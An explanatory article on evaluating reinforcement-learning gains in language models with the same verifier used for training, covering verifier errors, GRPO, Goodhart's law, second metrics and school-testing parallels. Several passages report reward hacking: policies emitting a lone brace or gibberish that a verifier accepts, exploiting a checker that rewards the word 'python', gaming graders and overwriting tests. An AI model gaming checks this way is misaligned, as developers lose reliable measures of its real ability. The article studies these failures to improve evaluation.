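# Training and evaluating a model with the same rule, and what a second metric can show

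## Rewards, metrics and the goal they stand for

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when the model can already write fluent text and answer questions. The score often comes from a fairly simple program, such as one that compares an answer with an answer key or runs code against tests. When developers later report how much the model has improved, they often measure the improvement with the same program, a practice called same-rule evaluation. A gain measured this way shows that the model has learned to satisfy the program, but not whether it has also become better at mathematics or programming. Finding that out requires a second metric, a measure of the same ability that was not used in training.

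### One problem and one answer key

A bag holds three red and three blue marbles, and a pupil draws one without looking. What is the chance that it is red? The answer key has "1/2". A language model receives the problem as its *prompt* and writes a *response*, which contains some working and then a final answer. A model in training is called a *policy*, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is normally the prompt and the action is the whole response. The model can therefore give different responses to the same problem, and training changes how likely each one is.

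A *verifier* applies a rule to the response and returns a score. For mathematics, the rule mostly concerns text. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the usual verifier as a program that extracts the answer from the response, normalises it (by removing stray spaces, for instance) and compares it with the answer key. The score is a *reward* when it is used to train the model, and an *evaluation metric* when it is averaged over a set of problems to report how good the model is. Xin notes that the same verifiers are used for both.

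Such a program does no mathematics, so a checker that matches strings may accept only one of "1/2" and "0.5", even though they are equal, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*. Normalisation helps only with cases somebody has thought of in advance. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes rule-based verifiers as large sets of hand-written equivalence rules that still miss edge cases such as a change of units. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the standard terms: rejecting a correct answer is a false negative, and accepting an incorrect one is a false positive.

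Xin tested four widely used answer checkers for both wrongly rejecting correct answers and wrongly accepting incorrect ones. When Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, the share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Adding a full stop could be enough to get an answer rejected. One of the four also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger, because it tolerated a relative error of one part in ten thousand.

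### How the reward changes the policy

The Allen Institute for AI introduced the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, in *Tulu 3* (2024). Before that, the reward in language-model training usually came from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* gave ten points for a correct answer and zero for any other answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek then popularized the approach with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen the models being trained exploit them in large training runs.

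DeepSeek used an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the policy writes a group of responses, sixteen in DeepSeek's case, and the verifier gives each response *i* a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* *A<sub>i</sub>*, which expresses how far a response lies above or below the average of its group. If *m* is the group's mean reward and *s* its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards are spread), then

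$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the policy from changing too fast, the training objective caps how much any one update can gain by shifting a response's probability, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. If all sixteen responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek trained the model this way for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

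Suppose the policy answers the marble problem sixteen times. Four responses end in "1/2", four end in "0.5" and eight are wrong. A strict string matcher gives the first four a reward of 1 and the other twelve a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each "1/2" response has an advantage of about +1.73 and every other response has one of about −0.58. The update therefore penalizes a response ending in "0.5" exactly as much as a wrong one.

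The policy can therefore raise its reward by getting the problem right more often, or by writing halves as fractions. If it learns only to write fractions, eight of sixteen responses will match the key instead of four. The score doubles from 25% to 50%, although the policy solves the problem no more often than before. Gupta and Joshi make the more general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

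### The trained rule, the reported metric and the goal

The *trained rule* is the scoring procedure that produced the reward, here the string match with everything it happens to accept and reject. The *reported metric* is the number in the paper or announcement. The *goal* is the ability that both are meant to stand for, here solving probability problems.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward the verifier produces, and they add that the intended reward is itself a choice. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through faulty working is a false positive, even if the program compares fractions correctly. Sometimes part of the rule used in training has little to do with the intended ability. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the first model's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing its reasoning between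 prescribed tags.

*Tulu 3* contains an example of same-rule evaluation on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. During training, the verifier took the last number in the response and compared it with the label. The evaluation did the same on GSM8K's separate test problems, where the score of the smaller of the two main models went from 84.3% to 87.6%. The test therefore used *held-out prompts* but no *held-out rule*, meaning a way of scoring that training had not used. The rule can affect scores considerably. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a more flexible way of finding the answer in the response raised reported scores by up to ten points in some cases, with no change to the models.

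The Tulu developers also set aside a group of benchmarks to use only on final models. This matters because a *second metric*, in the strict sense, is one that played no part in training the model or in choosing which version to report. For their smaller model, they picked the version with the best results on MATH and on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, so neither score is a second metric for that model in this sense.

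A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, and people sometimes say that a study's proxy equals its target. They can mean that the reported metric is the rule the model was trained with, which a reader can check in the methods section. They can also mean something much stronger, that the rule covers everything anyone wants from the model. If that were true, evaluating with the same rule on new prompts would provide all the evidence needed. GSM8K in Tulu 3 fits only the weaker meaning, because a model can get the final number right by luck or after bad reasoning.

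The stronger reading holds, or nearly holds, in some cases. If a company only needs output that its own parser can read, and that parser is the verifier, passing the check is the goal. Formal proof comes close. Lean, a proof checker, verifies every step of a proof, so a fallacious argument should not get through. But Gupta and Joshi observe that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. They cite an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, including statements with no real content and others that nobody could prove.

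### Overfitting, over-optimisation and memorisation

*Overfitting*, the older worry in machine learning, occurs when a model picks up peculiarities of its training examples, so its score on those examples rises while its score on new ones, by the same measure, gets worse. In *over-optimisation*, the score on the proxy rises even on new examples, while performance on the goal stays flat or declines. Lambert's *Lecture 9* calls over-optimisation a problem of measurement and overfitting a problem of generalisation. Held-out prompts expose overfitting, but they can miss over-optimisation completely, because the rule used in training has the same flaws when it scores new prompts.

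The best-known experiment on this is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human preferences, because asking people to judge every response would have cost too much. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised policies against the proxies alone, and scored the results with both. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score levelled off and then fell. With larger proxies, the fall came later and was gentler. Because the gold scores came from a model rather than from people, the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the effect than for its size in ordinary use.

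Something similar happens with verifiers. In Tulu 3, runs that drifted further from the starting model usually had lower averages across all benchmarks, and some runs of the smaller model reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse elsewhere. The developers call this over-optimisation. It is a mild form, because the losses were mostly in other abilities and the results don't show that arithmetic got worse. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a more severe case, in which a model that grades reasoning steps was used to reward whole responses, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

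Whereas over-optimisation describes the scores, *reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the policy's reward without serving the goal. Formal work has shown that this is possible whenever the proxy and the goal are not equivalent. The term is also used when a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests its code has to pass. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this "task gaming" and separates it from the exploitation of a faulty training reward. A model may game a task even if no training reward ever favoured doing so. The sense tied to the training reward is the relevant one for same-rule evaluation.

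A policy can also learn something narrower or broader. If it has memorised examples, it fails on new problems. If it has memorised the trained rule, like the policy that writes every half as "1/2", it solves new problems until the rule changes. Or it may have gained the ability itself. Lambert describes a card game that distinguishes the last two cases. Players combine four cards to reach 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as ten, but in the test they count as eleven, twelve and thirteen. A model that still treats a king as ten has learned the training rule rather than the game's arithmetic.

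| What the policy has learned | Training prompts, trained rule | New prompts, trained rule | New prompts, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular examples | high score | low | low |
| The trained rule | high | high | low |
| The ability | high | high | high |

Each row describes a pure type, but a real gain will often mix types. The last column also applies only if the policy can tell what the new rule is, since it can't know from skill alone that an examiner now wants decimals.

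### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these failures comes from economics. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in statistics is likely to break down when policymakers start using it to steer the economy. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin. Campbell's law is a similar principle about social indicators such as school test results.

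Goodhart's own version is the more exact guide for machine learning, because it concerns a relation between two things. Among the responses of an untrained policy, matching the key and understanding the problem may go together quite well. Training then puts pressure on the match alone. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the relation can break down:

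- Regressional: an imperfect proxy contains noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy to values where its old relation to the goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge misleads beyond the speeds it was built for.
- Causal: proxy and goal went together for some indirect reason, and intervening on the proxy leaves the goal where it was, so that a policy rewarded for long answers, which used to be the informative ones, merely writes more.
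- Adversarial: another agent with aims of its own exploits the metric, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that the variants often occur together, and in RLVR they can be hard to tell apart. The switch from "0.5" to "1/2" is causal because it changes the score without changing the mathematics. The adversarial variant is more contentious. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect to see it in 2022 because their models were too weak for such strategies. Lambert reports in a lecture that models in large-scale training now exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. Whether this counts as adversarial depends on whether the policy has aims of its own, and reinforcement alone can produce the behaviour without any.

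Optimising a proxy need not damage the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so cases with high proxy scores are still better on average, though not as good as their scores suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a similar model and finds that much depends on the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the effect is weak, but if extreme errors are common enough, the goal gets worse as the proxy rises among the very highest scores.

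## What a higher score on the trained rule shows

Suppose a model's score on its trained rule rises from 32% to 56.5% during training. The rise shows that the rule now accepts more of the model's responses. Whether the model also solves more problems depends on how often the rule accepts correct and incorrect answers, and on whether those rates changed during training.

### Two explanations for one score

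Training reinforces whatever the rule accepts, and almost every rule accepts some responses that miss the goal. A policy can therefore raise its score by giving more good answers or more of the bad answers that the rule accepts. Statisticians call this an identification problem because the score counts both together, and collecting more scores from the same rule doesn't separate them.

Let *a* be the share of the policy's answers that are good, *g* the share of good answers that pass the rule, and *b* the share of bad answers that pass. The score *S* is then

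$$S = a\,g + (1-a)\,b$$

In the terms of Cai and colleagues, *b* is the false-positive rate and 1 − *g* the false-negative rate.

In the example, the rule passes 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and 30% of the model's answers are good before training. Good answers contribute 28.5 points to the score and bad ones 3.5, for a total of 32%. If training leaves ability unchanged but raises the pass rate of bad answers to 40%, they contribute 28 points and the score rises to 56.5%. The model would also score 56.5% with the original pass rates if about 57% of its answers were good, so the same score can result from nearly doubled ability or from no gain in ability.

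*b* can rise even if the program that applies the rule stays the same. It is an average over the bad answers that the policy writes, and training can shift the policy towards bad answers that pass. The pass rate of good answers, *g*, can change for the same reason. When the policy in the marble example learned to write every half as "1/2", *g* rose from 50% to 100%, while *a* stayed at 50% and *b* at zero.

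Which of these movements deserves more suspicion depends on the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. With the rule-based checker, the main worry is that the policy has only learned the accepted format. With the language model, the policy could also drift towards the many incorrect answers that the checker accepts.

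### Error rates before and after training

If both pass rates stay fixed, the change in *S* equals *g* − *b* times the change in *a*, so a gain in the score can be converted into a gain in ability. In the example *g* − *b* is 0.9, so a rise of 24.5 points in *S* means the share of good answers rose by 27.2 points. If *b* has risen to 40% by the end of training, the same conversion shows an improvement that never happened. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

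A model can earn a higher training reward but score almost the same on a second metric. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python tasks, with five runs for each of two rewards. One reward used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On new tasks, where Zhang scored both groups with the larger test sets, they scored 0.20 points lower.

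The share of rewarded programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones did not grow during training. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so the weak tests inflated the score from the start. Both kinds of run improved by two to three points on new tasks from the same collection. Zhang limits the finding to small models and 400 training steps.

In an experiment from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the verifier passed a growing share of bad answers during training. It combined hand-written rules with a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise correct answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o separately graded responses to 1,000 training problems. The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the reward surged, and towards the end GPT-4o's score fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single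 symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. Fine-tuning had made the verifier more accurate on a fixed collection of answers, so it would have looked like the better choice in a test before training.

A checker that makes few errors at the start of training can still mislead the policy if the policy can find those errors and repeat them reliably. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an arithmetic experiment with a checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python". The policy ended up with 0.6% correct answers, against 85.6% when it trained with a clean checker. The policy did not exploit another flaw that gave the wrong reward only half the time.

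### Why new prompts do not settle the question

Testing a model on new problems rules out the possibility that it memorised particular answers, and developers often cite this to defend a score on the rule used in training. But a brace that gets past the verifier on a training problem will probably get past it on a test problem too.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much difference it makes whether the test problems are new. For each benchmark they trained one model on the training problems and another, the "oracle", directly on the test problems. They then ran both on the test problems. If *P*<sub>train</sub> and *P*<sub>test</sub> are the two models' accuracies there, the Oracle Performance Gap is

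$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

A large gap means having seen the test problems helps, but it barely helped with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. DeepScaler, MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the training problems | After training on the test problems |
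|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% |

The gap stayed below 2% with a smaller Qwen model, with Llama-3-8B, with another reinforcement-learning algorithm and on three more collections of reasoning questions. It was much larger with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. On MATH, the 7B model scored 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training problems and 64.2% after training on the test set. Both scores are below the 68.8% it had before fine-tuning, so these results don't show supervised fine-tuning at its best.

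Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer separate generalisation from simple pattern matching. A more favourable reading is that reinforcement learning taught a real skill that carried over completely to similar problems, which would also make the gap close to zero. The comparison can't decide between the two, because both models were trained and tested by checking their final answers. It does show that memorising test problems would have added very little to these scores. A developer who keeps the test problems separate has therefore ruled out an explanation that mattered little here, but *b* or *g* may still have changed.

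Some memorisation doesn't show in the averages. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model only on mathematics problems from the hardest of five levels, it scored 12 points higher than the untrained model on those problems. On new problems of that level, a checkpoint from the same kind of training scored only 2.5 points higher. Held-out prompts are therefore still useful, especially for hard problems.

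The same researchers tried two harder tests. They trained the 7B model on 2,000 closely related problems, then compared it with the untrained model on problems that were progressively less similar to those. The trained model scored 7.25 points higher on the most similar problems but 2.5 points lower on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point gap is a difference of two problems, though a 3B model showed the same pattern. The researchers also rewrote problems to include a rule that contradicts ordinary mathematics, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication. Accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on standard problems. They reported no score for the untrained model on the rewritten problems, so the drop may have little to do with reinforcement learning.

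### One model and three ways of reading its answers

A small experiment in 2026 kept the reward separate from the measurements. It used the GSM8K word problems and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with only half a billion parameters. Each run trained on 100 problems, with eight responses to each. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer between tags. Three simple programs, called extractors, looked for the answer:

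- The lenient extractor accepted a response if the right number appeared anywhere in it, including in the working.
- The last-number extractor took whichever number came last.
- The strict-tag extractor looked only between the tags.

To audit them, the experimenter collected 500 responses and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identify the final answer in each. On 50 responses that the experimenter had also labelled by hand, Claude agreed with the hand labels 48 times, and both disagreements came from mistakes in the hand labels. Based on the answers Claude identified, 140 of the 500 responses (28%) were correct.

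| Extractor | Correct responses accepted (of 140) | Incorrect responses accepted (of 360) | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 135 (96.4%) | 57 (15.8%) | 38.4% |
| Last number | 128 (91.4%) | 5 (1.4%) | 26.6% |
| Strict tag | 44 (31.4%) | 2 (0.6%) | 9.2% |

The middle columns are estimates of *g* and *b*. The same responses score anywhere from 9.2% to 38.4%, and the last-number extractor comes closest to the judge. A policy can satisfy the lenient extractor by mentioning the right number in passing. The strict-tag extractor rejects so many correct answers that a policy can raise its score a lot just by using the tags.

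One run rewarded only tag use, which rose from 43.8% of responses to 100%, so training succeeded completely by its own rule. Last-number accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%, mostly within the first 20 steps. The reward did not depend on the answer, so it did not penalize the loss of accuracy. Another run's reward weighted accuracy by the lenient extractor at 0.7 and tag use at 0.3. Tag use more than doubled, and last-number accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%.

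The run with the strict-tag reward is closer to what a developer might report in good faith. Its score rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, which could be mistaken for a near tripling of mathematical ability. Over the same period, tag use rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Before training, about 24% of tagged responses were correct. If the newly tagged responses were correct at the same rate, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to about 21%, which accounts for two thirds of the gain. When responses were scored by their last number, which needs no tags, accuracy rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%.

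With the lenient reward, the score rose from 37.7% to 49.8%. Some of that improvement also appears under a stricter measure, last-number accuracy, which rose from 25.8% to 33.5%. Tag use, which the lenient reward ignored, fell from 39.0% to 6.2%.

The experimenter expected the most accurate extractor to make the best reward. Whether it did depended partly on how the trained models produced their answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *sampled* decoding it draws each token at random according to its probabilities, as it does during training. In *greedy* decoding it always takes the most probable token. The final comparison used the judge for greedy responses and the last-number extractor for sampled ones:

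| Reward during training | Greedy decoding, scored by the judge | Sampled decoding, scored by last number |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46% | 26.5% |
| Lenient | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32% | 32.5% |
| Strict tag | 48% | 28.2% |

All three trained models beat the untrained one in sampled decoding. In greedy decoding, none was clearly better, and the last-number model was much worse. The two columns' different scorers explain little of this disagreement, since the untrained model scored about 44% by last number in greedy decoding. A plausible explanation is that training improved the model's average response but not its most probable one. A claim of progress therefore has to state both the decoding method and the rule.

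These results come from one random seed per run, a very small model and final tests on 50 problems, each worth two percentage points. The greedy scores of 46% and 48% are effectively tied, and even the fall to 32% could partly be chance. Some side effects may also depend on the model, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters used tags more, rather than less, after training on the lenient reward. The loss of accuracy in the tags-only run was much larger and steadier, and the audit of the extractors rests on 500 responses, so both deserve more confidence than the ranking of the rewards.

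### When the rule is the goal

If a rule passes every good answer and no bad one, *g* is 1, *b* is 0 and the score on new problems equals *a*. A second rule could then only add errors. For example, if the goal is to win chess games, the share of new games won measures success directly, even when the model was also trained with wins as the reward.

A higher score on the trained rule supports only a claim as narrow as the test. A program that beats one weak opponent by repeating the same trap has become better at beating that opponent, but it may still lose to everyone else. The result must also come from play. If the program can edit the file that stores the position, a recorded win may not mean that it won the game.

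Similarly, in formal proof, the checker must accept only valid proofs, and the surrounding software must count only what the checker has accepted. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes failures of both kinds in Lean. Before version 4.20.0, a bug allowed one proof-search command to report success without a properly verified proof, and at least three published solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 involved it. Benchmark files also often mark a missing proof with a placeholder that makes Lean treat the unproved statement as an axiom, so a policy can "prove" the statement by citing it. The remedies include using an up-to-date version of Lean, checking which axioms each proof uses, and marking open problems with a different keyword.

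The formal statement must also express the intended problem. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, solved a formal version of the mathematician Paul Erdős's Problem 124 that was weaker than the one he intended. People noticed the mistake only when the system found a trivial proof. Faulty statements can also lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems with proven defects that made them impossible to solve, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

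A subtler fault is a set of contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion can be proved. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports an example in a statement about the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A translation back into ordinary mathematics had seemed faithful, but two of the assumptions could not both be true. The project now replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof did not depend on the original conclusion.

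People still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) gives an AI-assisted Lean proof of a result in geometry. To look for faults, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought possible, or to refute one of the published results they relied on. It found one published claim that was wrong but had been formalized faithfully, and one formal statement that didn't match its source. The researchers also checked the formal statements of their main results by hand.

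Even if the checker is sound and the statement is faithful, the new problems have to resemble the ones the claim is about. A high success rate on school olympiad problems is weak evidence of ability in research mathematics. The rule must also cover everything the developer wants. If the developer wants proofs that mathematicians can read and learn from, acceptance by Lean is once again only a proxy.

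## Choosing a second metric that training has not used

A second metric that shares a lot with the training rule is easy to apply and interpret, but it misses many of the same errors. A metric that shares less can reveal more of those errors, though if its score stays flat, the reason is harder to find.

### From a different grader to real outcomes

The smallest change is to keep the criteria and replace the grader. For the policy that learned to write every half as "1/2", a developer could keep the answer key and use a checker that also accepts "0.5". The policy scores 50% on that checker both before and after training, so the gain disappears. The check takes little work because the new grader can score saved responses. It catches responses that exploit a quirk of one program or one language model, but not a mistake in the criteria. If a rubric gives points for length, a second judge or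 a whole panel of judges will also give those points to long answers.

A developer can also write new rules of the same kind. For example, the model might have to give the chance as a percentage or pick it from five options. IFBench does something similar for written instructions, using requirements that were not in training. New rules reveal habits that only fit the old ones, but they still don't measure what all rules of that kind leave out, such as the reasoning behind a final answer. Somebody has to write and test each rule, and the model has to produce new responses because the prompt must explain what the new rule requires.

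Another kind of metric could assess the reasoning itself. A grader could check full solutions for errors, or the model could be asked to find the mistake in someone else's solution. This can expose a policy that has only become good at guessing. But finding mistakes is partly a separate skill, so a policy could get better at solving problems without getting better at finding mistakes. Before treating a flat score as a lack of progress, the developer has to know how models that are better at mathematics perform on the new metric.

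Human judgement and real outcomes have the least in common with the training rule. A mathematician could read the solutions, or pupils could use the model as a tutor and then sit an exam. Both can reveal faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. However, expert graders are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and a confident wrong answer can persuade them. Exam results take even longer to collect, and they depend on the pupils' teachers as well as the model.

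### Four requirements

The second metric has to track the goal. To check this, people label a sample of responses as good or bad, and the developer counts how often the metric agrees. As with the trained rule's error rates, the sample should include responses from the end of training. The developer shouldn't expect perfect agreement, because people don't agree perfectly either. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an expert judge 278 recorded attempts at computer tasks. The expert matched the final labels, which an annotator had checked twice, in 80.9% of cases. The researchers had picked cases that left an AI judge unsure, so agreement would probably be higher on easier ones.

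A second metric adds little if it makes the same errors as the trained rule, as some automatic translation metrics do. Suppose the rule accepts 20% of bad responses and the second metric accepts 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept about 2% of bad responses. If both accept 8%, the second metric accepts 40% of the bad responses that the rule accepts, which are the ones training reinforces. Measuring this overlap requires running both on a set of responses that people have judged bad. Average scores can't show it, because a strict metric and a lenient one can accept the same bad responses.

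The metric must also be able to show improvement. If the untrained model already scores 95%, it can gain at most five points, and if it scores zero, real progress may not change the score. On 500 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance could easily hide a real gain of three points. A developer can test the metric in advance by scoring a weak model and a clearly stronger one. If the metric can't separate them, it won't detect a smaller improvement from training.

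Finally, the metric must have played no part in training or in choosing the model. Selection alone can inflate a score. Suppose twenty saved versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a developer tests each on a different set of 500 problems. The best of the twenty will score about 54% by luck. Testing them all on the same problems reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Checking this requirement means tracing every use of the metric, including in training any judge that supplied rewards, filtering training data and deciding when to stop. It also helps to name the second metric in advance, because trying five and reporting the one that rose can inflate the result in the same way.

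### What happened when schools changed the test

Schools had this problem before language models did. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that achievement tests can be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value and distort teaching when test scores become the goal. Campbell's law extends this to any social statistic. The more people use it to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

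One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where a programme paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. An outside evaluator found that they had taught the answers to questions from the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, but most people considered their teaching a scandal. The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, stresses that Campbell still considered measurement essential and wanted safeguards against manipulation.

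Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published the results for each school. In 1990 the researchers gave third-grade classes one of several other tests and compared the scores with the same pupils' results on Test B. The table shows how much lower the typical pupil scored on the other tests, in national percentile points and in months of schooling.

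| Test given by the researchers | Difference from the district's test | Drop in mathematics | Drop in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | New questions only | 0 points, 1 month | 2 points, 1 month |
| Test C | Another test in the same format | 16 points, 7 months | 4 points, 0 months |
| Alternate test | Same content, new types of question | 15 points, 7 months | 7 points, 3 months |

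The parallel form corresponds to held-out prompts scored by the trained rule. The district's mathematics results would have looked sound on that form alone. Test C corresponds to a new rule of the same kind, and the alternate test, which included open-ended questions, is closer to a different kind of measure. Both tests showed a large drop in mathematics.

The parallel form also helps answer the objection that pupils don't try hard on a test that has no consequences for them, because the parallel form had none and scores on it barely fell. The researchers admit that recent practice on Test B may have made up for some lost effort. The alternate test's open-ended questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers calibrated its scores against Test B in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one with high-stakes testing that used a different test.

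In the district's own mathematics figures, the median school's score fell from 4.25 to 3.7 when the district introduced Test B, then recovered to 4.3 by 1990. These are grade equivalents, so 3.7 is the national average for a pupil in the seventh month of third grade. But when the researchers gave Test C again in 1990, the median school scored only 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. Pupils had not necessarily become worse at mathematics, because preparation for Test C may have raised the 1986 score. The results fit a simpler pattern, in which schools did well on whichever test they were preparing for. A change in the pupil population is a less likely explanation, since the share from ethnic minorities had barely changed on average.

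The medians don't show how much the schools differed. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, and one of them scored more than three years lower. Five others did slightly better on Test C. A second metric can therefore show where a gain is doubtful as well as how doubtful it is on average.

The evidence for reading is weaker. Measured in months of schooling, pupils did about as well on Test C as on Test B. Scores on Test B had also hardly risen since 1987, so there was little gain to confirm. Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) with Koretz describes a project covering several districts, but these first results come from third graders in only one. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on inflated scores, objects that the district and its tests are not named, and calls the wider evidence thin. Outsiders can't check the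 results against public records. But secrecy was a condition of access, and even with it another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared political damage.

A comparison in Texas used public data. Pupils there had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate, and the results counted in evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". The state wrote new questions every year but kept the format and content very similar, so each year's test was again like evaluating a model on held-out prompts with the same rule used in training.

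Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Schools had little reason to prepare for NAEP because its results had no consequences for them. A national panel decides what NAEP covers, the test mixes several types of question, and teachers don't give it to their own classes. The researchers measured each gain as an effect size, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation.

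In fourth-grade reading, TAAS scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 between 1994 and 1998, depending on the group of pupils. NAEP scores rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, and they also rose nationally. Black and Hispanic pupils appeared to be catching up on TAAS, but there was almost no sign of this on NAEP. If pupils try less hard on NAEP, they presumably did so in both years, which would affect their scores in each year much more than the gain.

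The results were better in fourth-grade mathematics. Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, clearly more than pupils nationally, so part of the improvement was real. Their TAAS gains were larger, but that comparison is less exact because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS figures 1994 to 1998. In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained only slightly more on NAEP than pupils nationally.

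Another group at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had praised Texas for its NAEP results months earlier. The two reports addressed different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents them as a direct conflict. David Grissmer and colleagues compared states after adjusting for differences in their pupils, and found that Texas did better on NAEP than most. Klein and colleagues asked whether gains on the state test also appeared on NAEP. A state can do well on NAEP for its population even if its own test exaggerates progress.

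Robert Linn, one of the researchers on the 1991 study, has pointed out that the disagreement between TAAS and NAEP doesn't prove that NAEP is right. TAAS followed the Texas curriculum, and pupils may have learned things that NAEP doesn't test. A second metric is also much less useful when the people being evaluated can choose the sample. Texas had tried a different national test, but it let each participating school pick which classes took it.

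### Two verdicts on every training response

Developers of AI systems can compare metrics much more often than schools can, because a program can score every response during training. Wan and colleagues did this with agents that operate software by looking at screenshots and clicking. Their tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses hand-written rules to check whether the agent has completed a task. They used those rules as the reward for some policies, and for others they used the verdicts of one of three AI judges: CUAJudge, OS-Themis and their own SeekJudge. They scored every training response with the OSWorld rules, whichever reward they used.

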